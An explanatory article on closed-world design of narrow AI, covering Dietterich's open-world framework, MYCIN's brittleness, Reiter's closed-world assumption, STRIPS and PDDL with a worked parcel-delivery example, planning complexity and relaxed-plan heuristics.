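# Closed-world design of narrow AI systems: how planners and classifiers are built for a fixed task, and why they fail outside it

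## What makes an AI system closed-world?

A closed-world AI system performs a task whose objects, categories, actions and goals its designers listed or sampled in advance. Examples include programs that play chess, plan delivery routes, or sort X-ray images into a fixed set of diagnoses. Some are planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal. Others are classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set, usually after training on labelled examples. Closed-world design means building such systems on the premise that the list or sample contains everything relevant to the task.

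In *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Thomas Dietterich (2024) drew four nested regions. The innermost is the task, the space of problems the system has to handle. The second is everything the system can represent with its vocabulary of objects and features. The third is what the designers know, and the outermost is everything possible, which Dietterich presumes is unbounded. In his account, a system is narrow when it can represent nothing beyond its task. Such a system cannot reason about anything else because it has no way to describe it.

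Other writers define narrow AI by its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the term to AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones, and notes its wide use in medicine, advertising and banking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. Dietterich's definition covers what a system can represent as well as what people use it for. These may not match. For example, a program that uses a large language model to sort letters into six fixed categories has a closed list of categories, even though the model it contains is general-purpose.

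Dietterich's own example is a classifier for stream insects. The mix of insect species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water, so biologists catch specimens in a net, photograph them in the laboratory, and identify and count them. To automate the identification, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or other biological groups), and Dietterich and his colleagues trained a classifier that was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, the world has about 76,000, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for new classes at 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system would accept a fifth of the new items as familiar and reject a fifth of the familiar ones as new. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the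 classifier without first dealing with the new classes.

The designers already knew almost all of this. Entomologists know that streams hold more than 54 taxa, and everyone knows about leaves, but the classifier could not represent the other taxa or the leaves. Designers also leave out things they don't know about. A chest X-ray program that dates from before COVID-19 could not have included the disease, and the designers of an early automated car would not have known about the Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel.

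Dietterich's earlier address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), distinguished only two kinds of unknowns: known unknowns, the uncertainties a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture. By that test a leaf in the net is an unknown unknown, although any child could name it. The picture with four regions is more useful here because it separates what the program lacks from what its designers lack. Designers could add leaves to the system at any time they chose, but they could not have added COVID-19 in 2015 because nobody knew of it yet.

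### The two-step recipe

Dietterich describes closed-world design as two steps. First, the designers write a closed task description. For a diagnostic program, this is a fixed set of diseases and symptoms, and for a planner, it is a fixed language for stating goals over a fixed set of object types and relations, such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard notation for planning tasks). Then the designers optimise a problem solver for that description. They may collect data and train a classifier, train a policy (a rule for choosing actions), or customise a general reasoning engine for the task and tune its heuristics (the quick estimates that guide its search).

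The second step works entirely within the limits set by the first. More training can raise the insect classifier's accuracy on its 54 taxa, but it will not produce a 55th label, and a faster search will not find an action missing from the description. Still, as Dietterich pointed out in 2017, stating a problem as an optimisation makes clear what counts as a solution and allows proofs that a system is correct. He criticised the method for assuming that the objective is right, and added that the optimum often sits on the boundary of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

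Dietterich gave two reasons not to write a complete description of the world. First, nobody can enumerate every condition an action depends on or every consequence it has. Second, even if someone could write a complete model, it would be a bad thing to learn, because a learned model's error grows roughly with the ratio of its complexity to the amount of training data. A model of everything would therefore need an enormous data set. Leaving things out is part of what makes a closed system work, and the designer must choose what to leave out.

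### Ontology and brittleness

A system's ontology is the list of what it can represent. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy, and a common definition, which the page *Ontology (Definition)* traces to work of the early 1990s, is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization here means the objects and concepts that someone presumes to exist in an area of interest, and the relations among them. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined a program's ontology more plainly as the set of entities that its variables range over, which is essentially what the program can have information about.

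John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, applied the definition to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not really part of it. Users answered many questions about the current patient, but none of the program's variables took patients as values, and it never compared one patient's infection with another's. For this reason, McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from its experience.

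John McCarthy called programs of this kind brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limits. MYCIN, for example, was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, and when a user entered the name of a new bacterium, it returned "unrecognized response". When a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before. The cholera advice looked like any other recommendation, so unlike the "unrecognized response" message, it gave a doctor no sign that the program was of no help.

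MYCIN still performed well in its intended use, scoring better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. McCarthy also thought that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense. A brittle system can be very good inside its task, and a test that stays inside the task will not reveal the brittleness. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) adopted McCarthy's term and counted brittleness among the major limits on all large software, which breaks on problems its builders did not foresee. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought people fare better because they usually know several ways to do a thing and can switch when one fails.

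### The closed-world assumption

The phrase "closed world" has an older and more exact meaning in logic, where the closed-world assumption is the rule that any statement not known to be true is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) set out this rule for programs that answer questions by deduction from stored facts. Its example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database stores four of the twelve possible facts of the form "this teacher teaches this student".

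| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | stored | stored | |
| b | | stored | |
| c | | | stored |
| d | | | |

If asked who does not teach B, most people would look down the middle column and answer c and d. Ordinary logic doesn't give that answer, because it allows only conclusions that follow from the stored facts, and these four facts don't imply that c or d does not teach B. On this open-world reading, whether c or d teaches B is unknown, and the set of answers is empty. For the database to return c and d, somebody would also have to enter the eight negative facts, one for each blank cell, such as "c does not teach B".

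The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every elementary statement that cannot be proved from the database. Answers then follow from the stored facts and the added negations together, so the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is {c, d}. The computer never has to write the negations out. Reiter showed that it can find who teaches B, which is {a, b}, and subtract that set from the list of all teachers.

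Leaving out negative facts saves a lot of space, because they usually far outnumber positive ones. In a school with 100 teachers and 2,000 students, where each student has six teachers, there are 12,000 pairs in which the teacher teaches the student and 188,000 in which the teacher does not. Airlines likewise list only the flights they run. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that it does not.

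Reiter wrote that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school does not know whether teacher a teaches C, it cannot leave the cell blank, because a blank cell means no. Reiter thought that most applications warrant this assumption. It is easiest to accept when the record keeper also decides the facts, as an airline does with its timetable. It is harder to accept for a hospital's list of a patient's allergies, where a missing entry may only mean that nobody has tested the patient.

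The rule behaves oddly in two other ways. First, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Adding the fact that d teaches B shrinks the answer from {c, d} to {c}, because d was in the answer only while that fact was missing. Second, the rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose the database holds only the statement "a or b has property P". Neither "a has P" nor "b has P" can be proved, so the rule adds the negation of each, and together the two negations contradict the original statement. Reiter proved that a consistent database avoids this problem if it is a Horn database, one in which each clause makes at most one positive claim. Plain facts and rules of the form "if this and this, then that" meet this condition, but "a or b has property P" doesn't because it contains two positive claims.

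### What a design can fix

Reiter's rule assumes that the database's facts are complete. His answer also requires a complete list of objects, because a fifth teacher who appears nowhere in the database might not teach B either. Reiter later named the separate assumptions in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*. The closed-world assumption concerns which relations hold. Domain closure is the assumption that only the individuals in the database exist, and the unique-name assumption is that different names stand for different individuals.

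Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, considers a table in which supplier A supplies part p1 and supplier B supplies part p2. Suppose we then learn that an unidentified supplier supplies p3. We can still infer that A does not supply p2, but not that A does not supply p3, because the unidentified supplier might be A. A database can represent this uncertainty if its designers drop the unique-name assumption for the unidentified supplier.

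Robots and vision systems constantly encounter objects that their designers did not list in advance. Objects in the world do not "preannounce their existence like the cast of a play", as the review article *Unifying Logic and Probability* puts it. A program that works from pixels or text has to infer which objects are present, whereas database languages such as SQL start from a complete list. Categories can be missing as well as individual objects, so a system may have no representation of a particular insect or of its whole species.

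A design can also assume that each action has fixed effects. A car's controller contains some model of what happens when the wheels turn or the brakes go on. A flat tyre or a loss of power steering, both of which Dietterich lists among the novelties of open worlds, changes the result of a command without adding any new object for the controller to recognise.

Finally, designers fix the goal, or the score that stands in for it. In 2017, Dietterich gave the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that took the command literally could break laws, injure pedestrians or kill its occupants. Even if the car had complete facts, a complete list of objects and a correct model of its own motion, the goal would still leave out most of what the passenger cares about.

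A system can fail through any one of these four kinds of closure while the others hold. Chess is a convenient illustration because its rules are fully written down. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives chess examples for a list of novelties from a US defence research programme. If rooks and bishops swap starting squares, the facts about the opening position have changed. A board with extra columns has new objects. If capturing a piece also removes the piece that captured it, an action has a new effect, and if a player wins by taking one piece of each type, the goal is new. The list also includes an opponent who tries an unfamiliar opening, which changes none of the rules.

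Classifiers fit this scheme with one difference. A classifier is closed in its labels and data, but it makes no closed-world assumption in Reiter's sense, because it does not treat a missing statement as false the way Reiter's database does when it returns "no" for a pair it does not contain. Creighton (2018), in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, reports Dietterich's explanation that the usual way of training a classifier "implicitly assumes" a world of only, say, a thousand kinds of object. A new object then gets one of those thousand labels. The insect classifier, for example, returns the name of an insect for a leaf unless someone adds a way to reject inputs.

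Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment machine learning*, lists what ordinary machine learning holds constant: the set of labels, the features that describe each input, the data distribution, and the training objective. His example is a program that uses sensors to monitor a forest for diseases. An invasive insect can bring a disease for which the program has no label. The features change as some sensors run out of battery and others join the network. The assumption of a fixed data distribution is harder to notice, because a program trained on summer signals may do much worse in winter even if it has a label for every disease and every sensor still works.

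## How is a task described to a planner?

Before a planner can search for a plan, somebody has to write down the facts that can hold, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. The usual format goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed around 1970 to plan for a robot called Shakey.

### STRIPS

Shakey was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator. It carried a television camera, an optical rangefinder and touch-sensitive feelers, and it rolled through a few rooms pushing large boxes around. According to *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993), it got its name because the camera shook so much when the robot moved.

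STRIPS kept a world model, a set of logical formulas about the robot's surroundings. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give the example of a robot at location a, with box B at location b and box C at location c. The model for this situation contains three formulas:

```
ATR(a)
AT(B, b)
AT(C, c)
```

The model could also contain general rules, for example that an object in one place is not in any other place. Goals were formulas too, so "Get boxes B and C to location a" became AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). STRIPS had solved the problem once it reached a model from which a theorem prover could derive that formula.

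For each thing the robot could do, STRIPS had an operator that described the effect on the model. This is the operator for pushing an object k from m to n:

| Part of push(k, m, n) | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m), AT(k, m) | The robot and the object must both be at m |
| Delete list | ATR(m), AT(k, m) | Neither is at m any longer |
| Add list | ATR(n), AT(k, n) | Both are now at n |

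Applying an operator changes only the model. To move an actual box, Shakey had to run a separate routine, and the result often differed from what the model predicted.

Formulas on neither list stay in the model. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained why they chose this rule in *STRIPS*, a technical note on the unfinished program. An earlier system by Cordell Green planned purely by proving theorems, and it needed an axiom for every relation that an action did not change, such as the positions of objects when the robot moves. After each move, the theorem prover might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. STRIPS avoided these proofs by assuming that anything not mentioned in an operator stays as it was.

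Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called this the "STRIPS assumption" and thought it part of what was arguably the program's key technical contribution. They also judged STRIPS extremely limited because it assumed that only one action happens at a time, that nothing changes except through the planned actions, and that actions take effectively no time.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a small example with three rooms in a row. The robot is in the first room, a box is in the second, and the goal is to have a box in the first. STRIPS found a two-step plan, which was to go through the door into the second room and then push the box back through the same door. The model listed each door once and included a general rule that a door from x to y also leads from y to x.

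### PDDL

In 1998 a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale published PDDL so that all the planners in a competition could work on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote in the manual, *PDDL*, that the language should express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates (the properties and relations that can hold), the possible actions and their effects. They left out "advice", such as hints about which action to use for which goal. If the problems had included hints, the competition would partly have compared the hints instead of the planners. They admitted that leaving out advice gave the language an "almost perverse aura of neutrality", and they expected almost every planner to need some advice and to extend the notation in its own way.

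A PDDL task has two parts, a domain and a problem, which usually come in separate files. *GenePlan* (2026), which uses large language models to produce plans for PDDL tasks, gives a typical definition in which the domain consists of types, predicates and actions, and the problem consists of objects, an initial state and a set of goal states. One domain file can serve many problem files. For example, a delivery company could describe driving and loading once, then write a new problem file each morning with that day's parcels.

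### A small task in full

Suppose that rooms A, B and C lie in a row. A robot starts in A, parcel p1 lies in B, and parcel p2 lies in C. The robot can carry both parcels, and the goal is to have both in A. The domain file could look like this:

```
(define (domain parcels)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room parcel)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - room)
    (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?r - room)
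    (carrying ?p - parcel)
    (connected ?r1 ?r2 - room))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (parcel-at ?p ?r))
    :effect (and (carrying ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?r))))

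  (:action drop
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (carrying ?p))
    :effect (and (parcel-at ?p ?r) (not (carrying ?p)))))
```

The first line names the domain. The `:requirements` line declares which PDDL features the file uses, here STRIPS-style actions and types, so a planner that lacks them can reject the file immediately. The `:types` line lists the two kinds of object. The `:predicates` section lists the four kinds of fact that the planner can represent. Names that begin with a question mark are variables.

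The planner does not interpret the names. Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that a predicate gets its meaning only from the actions that change it and the facts in the initial state. If we replaced `connected` with `xyz` throughout both files, the planner would find the same plans.

The action `move` takes two rooms. The robot must be in the first room, which must connect to the second. The effect puts the robot in the second room and removes it from the first. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the effect marks the facts to delete with `not`.

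The action `pick` requires the robot and the parcel to be in the same room. Afterwards the robot is carrying the parcel, and the parcel is no longer in the room. A carried parcel therefore has no location for `move` to update. In the 1998 manual's own example, someone wants to take a briefcase and a dictionary to the office but leave a paycheck at home. Objects in the briefcase, unlike the carried parcel, keep their locations, so the action that moves the briefcase needs a conditional effect that also moves everything inside it.

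The action `drop` reverses `pick`. The problem file then fills in the particular case:

```
(define (problem fetch-both)
  (:domain parcels)
  (:objects A B C - room
            p1 p2 - parcel)
  (:init (robot-at A)
         (parcel-at p1 B) (parcel-at p2 C)
         (connected A B) (connected B A)
         (connected B C) (connected C B))
  (:goal (and (parcel-at p1 A) (parcel-at p2 A))))
```

The `:domain` line links this file to the domain file. The `:objects` lines name every object, the `:init` lines list every fact true at the start, and the `:goal` line lists the facts that must be true at the end. The file contains no advice on how to reach the goal, such as collecting both parcels before going home.

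### States and the plan

A predicate applied to particular objects, such as `(robot-at A)`, is an atom. A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment, so the initial state is simply the seven atoms under `:init`. An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains all of its preconditions. The next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

To compute the state that results from an action, the planner removes the atoms the action deletes, then inserts the atoms it adds, and copies everything else. The order matters only if an action deletes and adds the same atom, in which case the atom ends up true.

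The plan below has eight steps. The last column leaves out the four `connected` atoms, which are true throughout.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Other true atoms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | robot-at A, parcel-at p1 B, parcel-at p2 C |
| 1 | move A B | robot-at A, connected A B | robot-at B, parcel-at p1 B, parcel-at p2 C |
| 2 | pick p1 B | robot-at B, parcel-at p1 B | robot-at B, carrying p1, parcel-at p2 C |
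| 3 | move B C | robot-at B, connected B C | robot-at C, carrying p1, parcel-at p2 C |
| 4 | pick p2 C | robot-at C, parcel-at p2 C | robot-at C, carrying p1, carrying p2 |
| 5 | move C B | robot-at C, connected C B | robot-at B, carrying p1, carrying p2 |
| 6 | move B A | robot-at B, connected B A | robot-at A, carrying p1, carrying p2 |
| 7 | drop p1 A | robot-at A, carrying p1 | robot-at A, parcel-at p1 A, carrying p2 |
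| 8 | drop p2 A | robot-at A, carrying p2 | robot-at A, parcel-at p1 A, parcel-at p2 A |

Each row's preconditions appear in the state of the row above or among the `connected` atoms, and the last state contains both goal atoms, so the plan is valid. No shorter plan exists, because each parcel needs one pick and one drop, and the robot needs at least two moves to reach C and two to come back.

The states of this task differ only in the atoms that actions can change. Planning researchers call `connected` a static predicate because no action changes its atoms. The other three predicates give 11 atoms that can change: three for the robot's position, six for the parcels' positions and two for carrying. Each can be true or false, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. Most of these are impossible, such as those with the robot in two rooms at once or a parcel in no place at all. The robot can be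 in any of three rooms, and each parcel can be in one of those rooms or in the robot's arms, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 reachable states. Each additional parcel multiplies this number by four, so a task with ten parcels has 3,145,728 reachable states.

Neither file contains a rule that the robot can be in only one room. The robot is in one room at a time because the initial state gives it one position and every move deletes one position and adds another. If someone mistakenly adds `(robot-at C)` to the initial state, the robot is in A and C at once. The planner can then produce a plan in which the robot picks up p2 in C, drops it in A, moves from C to B while also staying in A, picks up p1 in B and drops it in A. This plan has only five steps and satisfies every rule in the two files, but no robot could carry it out.

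### Where the description is closed

The files leave out nearly everything about the building, and PDDL has a fixed way of treating what they leave out.

Atoms missing from the initial state are false. This is Reiter's closed-world assumption applied to the start of a plan. `(connected A C)` is not on the list, so there is no door between A and C. In STRIPS, by contrast, the theorem prover could prove that a box was absent from a room only if some formula implied it. In basic PDDL, the designer does not need such formulas but has to list every true atom, including one for each direction through a door. The 1972 model covered both directions with one general rule.

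A line missing from the task description can make a problem unsolvable. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) gives an example in which a truck in Rome has to reach Paris with half a tank of fuel, enough for one leg of a journey. The initial state lists a direct road from Rome to Paris and a two-leg route through Berlin. If the designer forgot to list the direct road, no plan would exist, and the planner would report the same result as if the road really did not exist.

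A planner takes account only of the objects listed in the problem file. Suppose a third parcel is in B but is not listed. PDDL allows the goal "every parcel is in A" if the domain declares the right requirement, but Fox and Long define such a goal as shorthand for one statement per listed object. Here it means that p1 and p2 are in A, so the same eight steps achieve it while the third parcel stays in B.

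Facts that an action does not mention stay as they were. The 1998 manual took this rule from STRIPS. When the robot moves from B to C in step 3, p2 stays in C because `move` does not mention parcels. Without the rule, the designer would have to state that `move` leaves parcels and doors alone, that `pick` leaves the robot and the doors alone, and so on. But a designer who forgets an effect gets no warning. If `pick` lacked the line that removes the parcel from the room, p1 would be both in B and in the robot's arms after step 2. The robot could drop p1 in A, go back to B and pick it up again.

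Conditions that the designer leaves out do not apply either. Our domain file sets no limit on the robot's load, so the robot can carry both parcels at once, and could carry a hundred.

### What became of the ":open-world" flag?

PDDL originally let designers switch off the first of these rules. According to Ghallab and colleagues, atoms missing from the initial state are assumed false unless the domain declares the requirement `:open-world`.

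In the parcel task, suppose nobody knows where p2 is, so the designer leaves out `(parcel-at p2 C)`. By default, this means that p2 is in no room and the robot is not carrying it, so no plan exists. With the flag, it correctly means that the position of p2 is unknown. The robot still can't be sure of fetching p2, because `pick` works only in the room where the parcel is, and none of the three actions lets the robot look. The designer would also need to add an action for finding out where p2 is.

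The 1998 language also let designers include an action without fully knowing its preconditions. They could build large actions out of smaller ones, and mark an action as usable only inside a larger one. According to the manual, this marking was for actions whose preconditions are sure to hold in some standard contexts, even though nobody fully knows what they are.

The next competition dropped both features. Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, cut the language down to two requirement flags, `:strips` and `:adl` (a richer set of conditions and effects), although his grammar also lists `:typing`. He removed `:open-world` and stated in a footnote that negative atoms are true by the closed-world assumption. He also made the object list compulsory, whereas in 1998 designers could leave out an object if its type was clear from the initial state.

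Bacchus did not explain why he dropped the `:open-world` flag. The International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, a history of the language, notes that he left out many features that the competition had not used. The flag was also awkward to combine with the rest of the language. A related flag, `:true-negation`, switched on `:open-world` too, and the 1998 manual warned that `:true-negation` interacted with rules for deriving facts in ways that were hard to understand and that "the management takes no responsibility for the outcome".

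All later versions of PDDL build on the 2000 subset, from which Bacchus cut both the rules for deriving facts and `:open-world`. The rules returned in 2004, but `:open-world` did not. *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) lists 16 requirement flags, none of which lifts the closed-world assumption. A community reference by Green and Dolejsi, *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, rates planners' support for `:open-world` as "Poor/None" and its use as "Rare/None", though it notes that some planners offer the option as a run-time setting.

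Researchers still use the closed core of PDDL. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses STRIPS-style PDDL with types, and defines classical planning as planning in an environment that is discrete, deterministic (each action has exactly one result in a given state) and fully observable (the planner knows every relevant fact).

### What later versions added

PDDL grew with almost every competition, and designers can now use it to describe much more than rooms and parcels, but they still have to list most of what they describe in advance.

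| Version | Competition | Main additions | What the designer still has to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2002 | Numbers, durations, measures of plan quality | Every object |
| 2.2 | 2004 | Derived predicates, timed outside events | Every outside event and its time |
| 3.0 | 2006 | Preferences, constraints on the whole plan | Every preference and constraint |
| 3.1 | 2008 | Functions whose values are objects | Every object that can be a value |

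Numbers make resources much easier to describe. In the older style, Fox and Long's truck has three fuel levels, represented by objects called full, half and empty. In PDDL2.1, fuel can be a quantity that falls with each journey, and the designer can ask for the plan that uses the least fuel. Actions can also have durations, so one can start while another is still running. A number that the initial state leaves out is undefined, which is a little more open than treating it as zero. The practical result is similar, because a comparison with an undefined number is never satisfied, so an action that requires that comparison cannot run.

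Fox and Long did not allow numbers as parameters of an action. To include an action for flying at a given altitude, for example, the designer must list a finite set of altitudes. Their philosophical reason was that "there are only a finite number of objects in the world". They also had a practical reason, which was that many planners fill in the parameters of every action before they start to search, and this works only if the resulting list of actions is finite. In the parcel task there are nine ways to fill in `move` and six each for `pick` and `drop`, so the planner gets 21 actions, five of which it can never use because the rooms do not connect.

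The 2004 version of PDDL relaxed the STRIPS assumption that only the planned actions change anything. It lets a designer state that a shop opens at 9 and closes at 20, whatever the robot does. According to the International Planning Competition, such events are very common in practice, since people work fixed hours and daylight comes and goes. But the designer has to give the planner each event and its time beforehand, so this does not help with a door that somebody happens to shut. The PDDL+ extension also covers processes that run on their own once triggered, such as a tank that keeps filling after a robot opens a tap, but the designer has to describe these too.

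PDDL3.0 added constraints on the states a plan passes through, as well as on its final state. If the robot must never carry both parcels at once, it has to make two trips, and the shortest plan grows from eight steps to ten. If the designer writes this rule as a preference instead, the planner may still return the eight-step plan, with a lower score. Preferences help when a designer's aims conflict, but an aim that nobody writes down still has no effect on which plan the planner chooses.

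PDDL 3.1 allowed functions that return objects, so that `location(p1)` can have the value B. Fox and Long had earlier considered and rejected such functions, partly because a function might lead to objects outside the original list. Version 3.1 kept the list closed by requiring the value of such a function to be an object of the problem (International Planning Competition, *Changes in PDDL 3.1*, 2008).

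Some planning languages can describe uncertainty. PPDDL can give an action several possible outcomes with probabilities, and RDDL also allows facts that the planner cannot see. In both, the designer still supplies the outcomes and their probabilities.

Boddy (2003), in *Imperfect Match*, criticized the fixed list of objects because it prevents PDDL2.1 from describing actions that create or destroy objects, and gave the example of image-processing software that produces intermediate files. The same difficulty would arise if our robot could build a crate and pack both parcels into it. The designer could list a few crates in advance and mark each as not yet built, but would then have to decide how many crates the robot could ever need.

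## How does a planner find a plan, and what does it guarantee?

Planners usually find a plan by searching forward through states. The planner starts from the initial state, lists the applicable actions, computes the state each one produces, and repeats this from those states until it reaches one that contains the goal. In the parcel task, the robot's only possible first action is to move from A to B. From there, it can go back to A, go on to C, or pick up p1. Going back to A recreates the initial state, so the planner discards that option.

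The simplest version is breadth-first search, which examines every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. The first plan it finds is as short as possible. It can easily handle the 48 reachable states of the parcel task, but with 20 parcels there would be about 3.3 trillion. For larger tasks, the planner needs a way to choose which states to examine first.

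### How hard is planning?

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

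Planning needs little memory because a state is just a record of which atoms are true, but plans can be extremely long. For example, a task might have a row of 20 switches, all off, and 20 actions, one to turn on each switch. An action can turn on its switch only when every switch to the right is on, and it turns all of those off. The switches then count upwards in binary, so turning them all on takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps.

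Bylander showed how to decide whether such a plan exists without storing it. To check whether one state leads to another within a million steps, the computer tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way, reusing the memory from the first half for the second. Halving a million about 20 times brings it down to one, so the computer never has to store more than a few dozen states, but it may have to try an enormous number of halfway points.

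Researchers show that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with modest memory, by turning computer programs into planning tasks. Helmert and Röger's university course *Planning and Optimization* (2025) describes a construction in which the atoms record the contents of a simple computer's memory, each action carries out one step of its program, and the goal is reached when the program outputs yes. A planner that solved every such task quickly could also quickly answer any question in PSPACE.

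Simplifying the actions doesn't make planning much easier. Bylander proved that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With at most one of each, it is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody yet knows whether this case is any harder than those problems, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

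These results concern the worst case, and particular domains can be much easier. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, but finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard.

Planning also gets harder when the description leaves more open, and Helmert and Röger list results for several extensions. If actions can have more than one outcome, planning moves up to the complexity class EXP and needs exponential time in the worst case. If the planner also cannot see the whole state, this rises to doubly exponential time. With numbers, most versions are undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. The closed assumptions of basic PDDL therefore keep the search manageable, as well as saving the designer some writing.

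### Estimates that ignore deletions

A planner has to work for any domain, so its heuristic can't be written by hand for each one. The planner must estimate each state's distance from the goal using the task description. The most successful way to do this is to solve an easier version of the task, called the relaxed task. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines it as the original task without the delete lists of its actions. Once a fact becomes true, it then stays true, so a robot that moves from room A to room B ends up in both rooms.

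The relaxed parcel task has a plan of six actions:

1. move A B
2. pick p1 B
3. move B C
4. pick p2 C
5. drop p1 A
6. drop p2 A

The robot can drop the parcels in A without going back because, in the relaxed task, it still counts as being in A after it moves away. No relaxed plan is shorter, since the robot has to reach B and C, and each parcel needs one pick and one drop. The real task takes eight actions because the robot also has to move back to A twice.

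When actions delete nothing and have only positive preconditions, a computer can quickly determine whether a plan exists. Finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains, so planners usually approximate it.

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, estimate the cost of each atom separately. An atom p that is already true costs nothing. Otherwise, its cost is

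g(p) = the minimum, over all actions a that add p, of 1 + g(preconditions of a)

To get the cost of several atoms together, the planner either adds their costs, which gives the additive estimate, or takes the largest, which gives the maximum estimate. In the parcel task, the atoms that matter have these costs:

| Atom | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| robot-at B | move A B | 1 + 0 = 1 |
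| robot-at C | move B C | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| carrying p1 | pick p1 B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| carrying p2 | pick p2 C | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| parcel-at p1 A | drop p1 A | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| parcel-at p2 A | drop p2 A | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Each of these actions has at most one precondition with a nonzero estimate, so adding the estimates and taking their maximum give the same numbers in this table. The two methods differ only at the goal, which consists of the last two atoms. There the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, and the maximum is 4.

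The additive estimate is one higher than the cost of the relaxed plan because it counts the move from A to B twice, once for each parcel. The planner FF, which dominated the 2000 competition, avoids this double counting. In the version Helmert (2026) teaches in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, FF works backwards from the goal through the lowest-cost actions and counts each action once, which gives 6 in our task.

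### Which estimates keep A* optimal?

A* is a search method that continues from the state with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the cost of getting there and h is the estimated cost of reaching the goal. Suppose h is the cost of the best relaxed plan. After the robot moves to B, it can pick up p1, which gives g + h = 2 + 5 = 7, or go on to C, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. A* tries picking up p1 first. Both choices lead to plans with eight actions, because the robot can also collect p1 on its way back.

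A* returns an optimal plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the true cost. Suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs 8. Every state still waiting to be expanded then has a value of at least 8, and with an admissible heuristic, no plan through a state can cost less than that state's value. If the heuristic overestimated, a state on a lower-cost plan could have a value above 8, and A* would return the plan that costs 8 without expanding that state.

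The maximum estimate and the cost of the best relaxed plan are both admissible. The additive and FF estimates are not, although both are below the true cost of 8 in our task. The additive estimate soon overestimates the cost if more parcels start in the same place. The last column below is for ten parcels that all start in C.

| Estimate | Parcel task | Ten parcels in C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
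| Best relaxed plan | 6 | 22 |
| FF | 6 | 22 |
| Additive | 7 | 40 |
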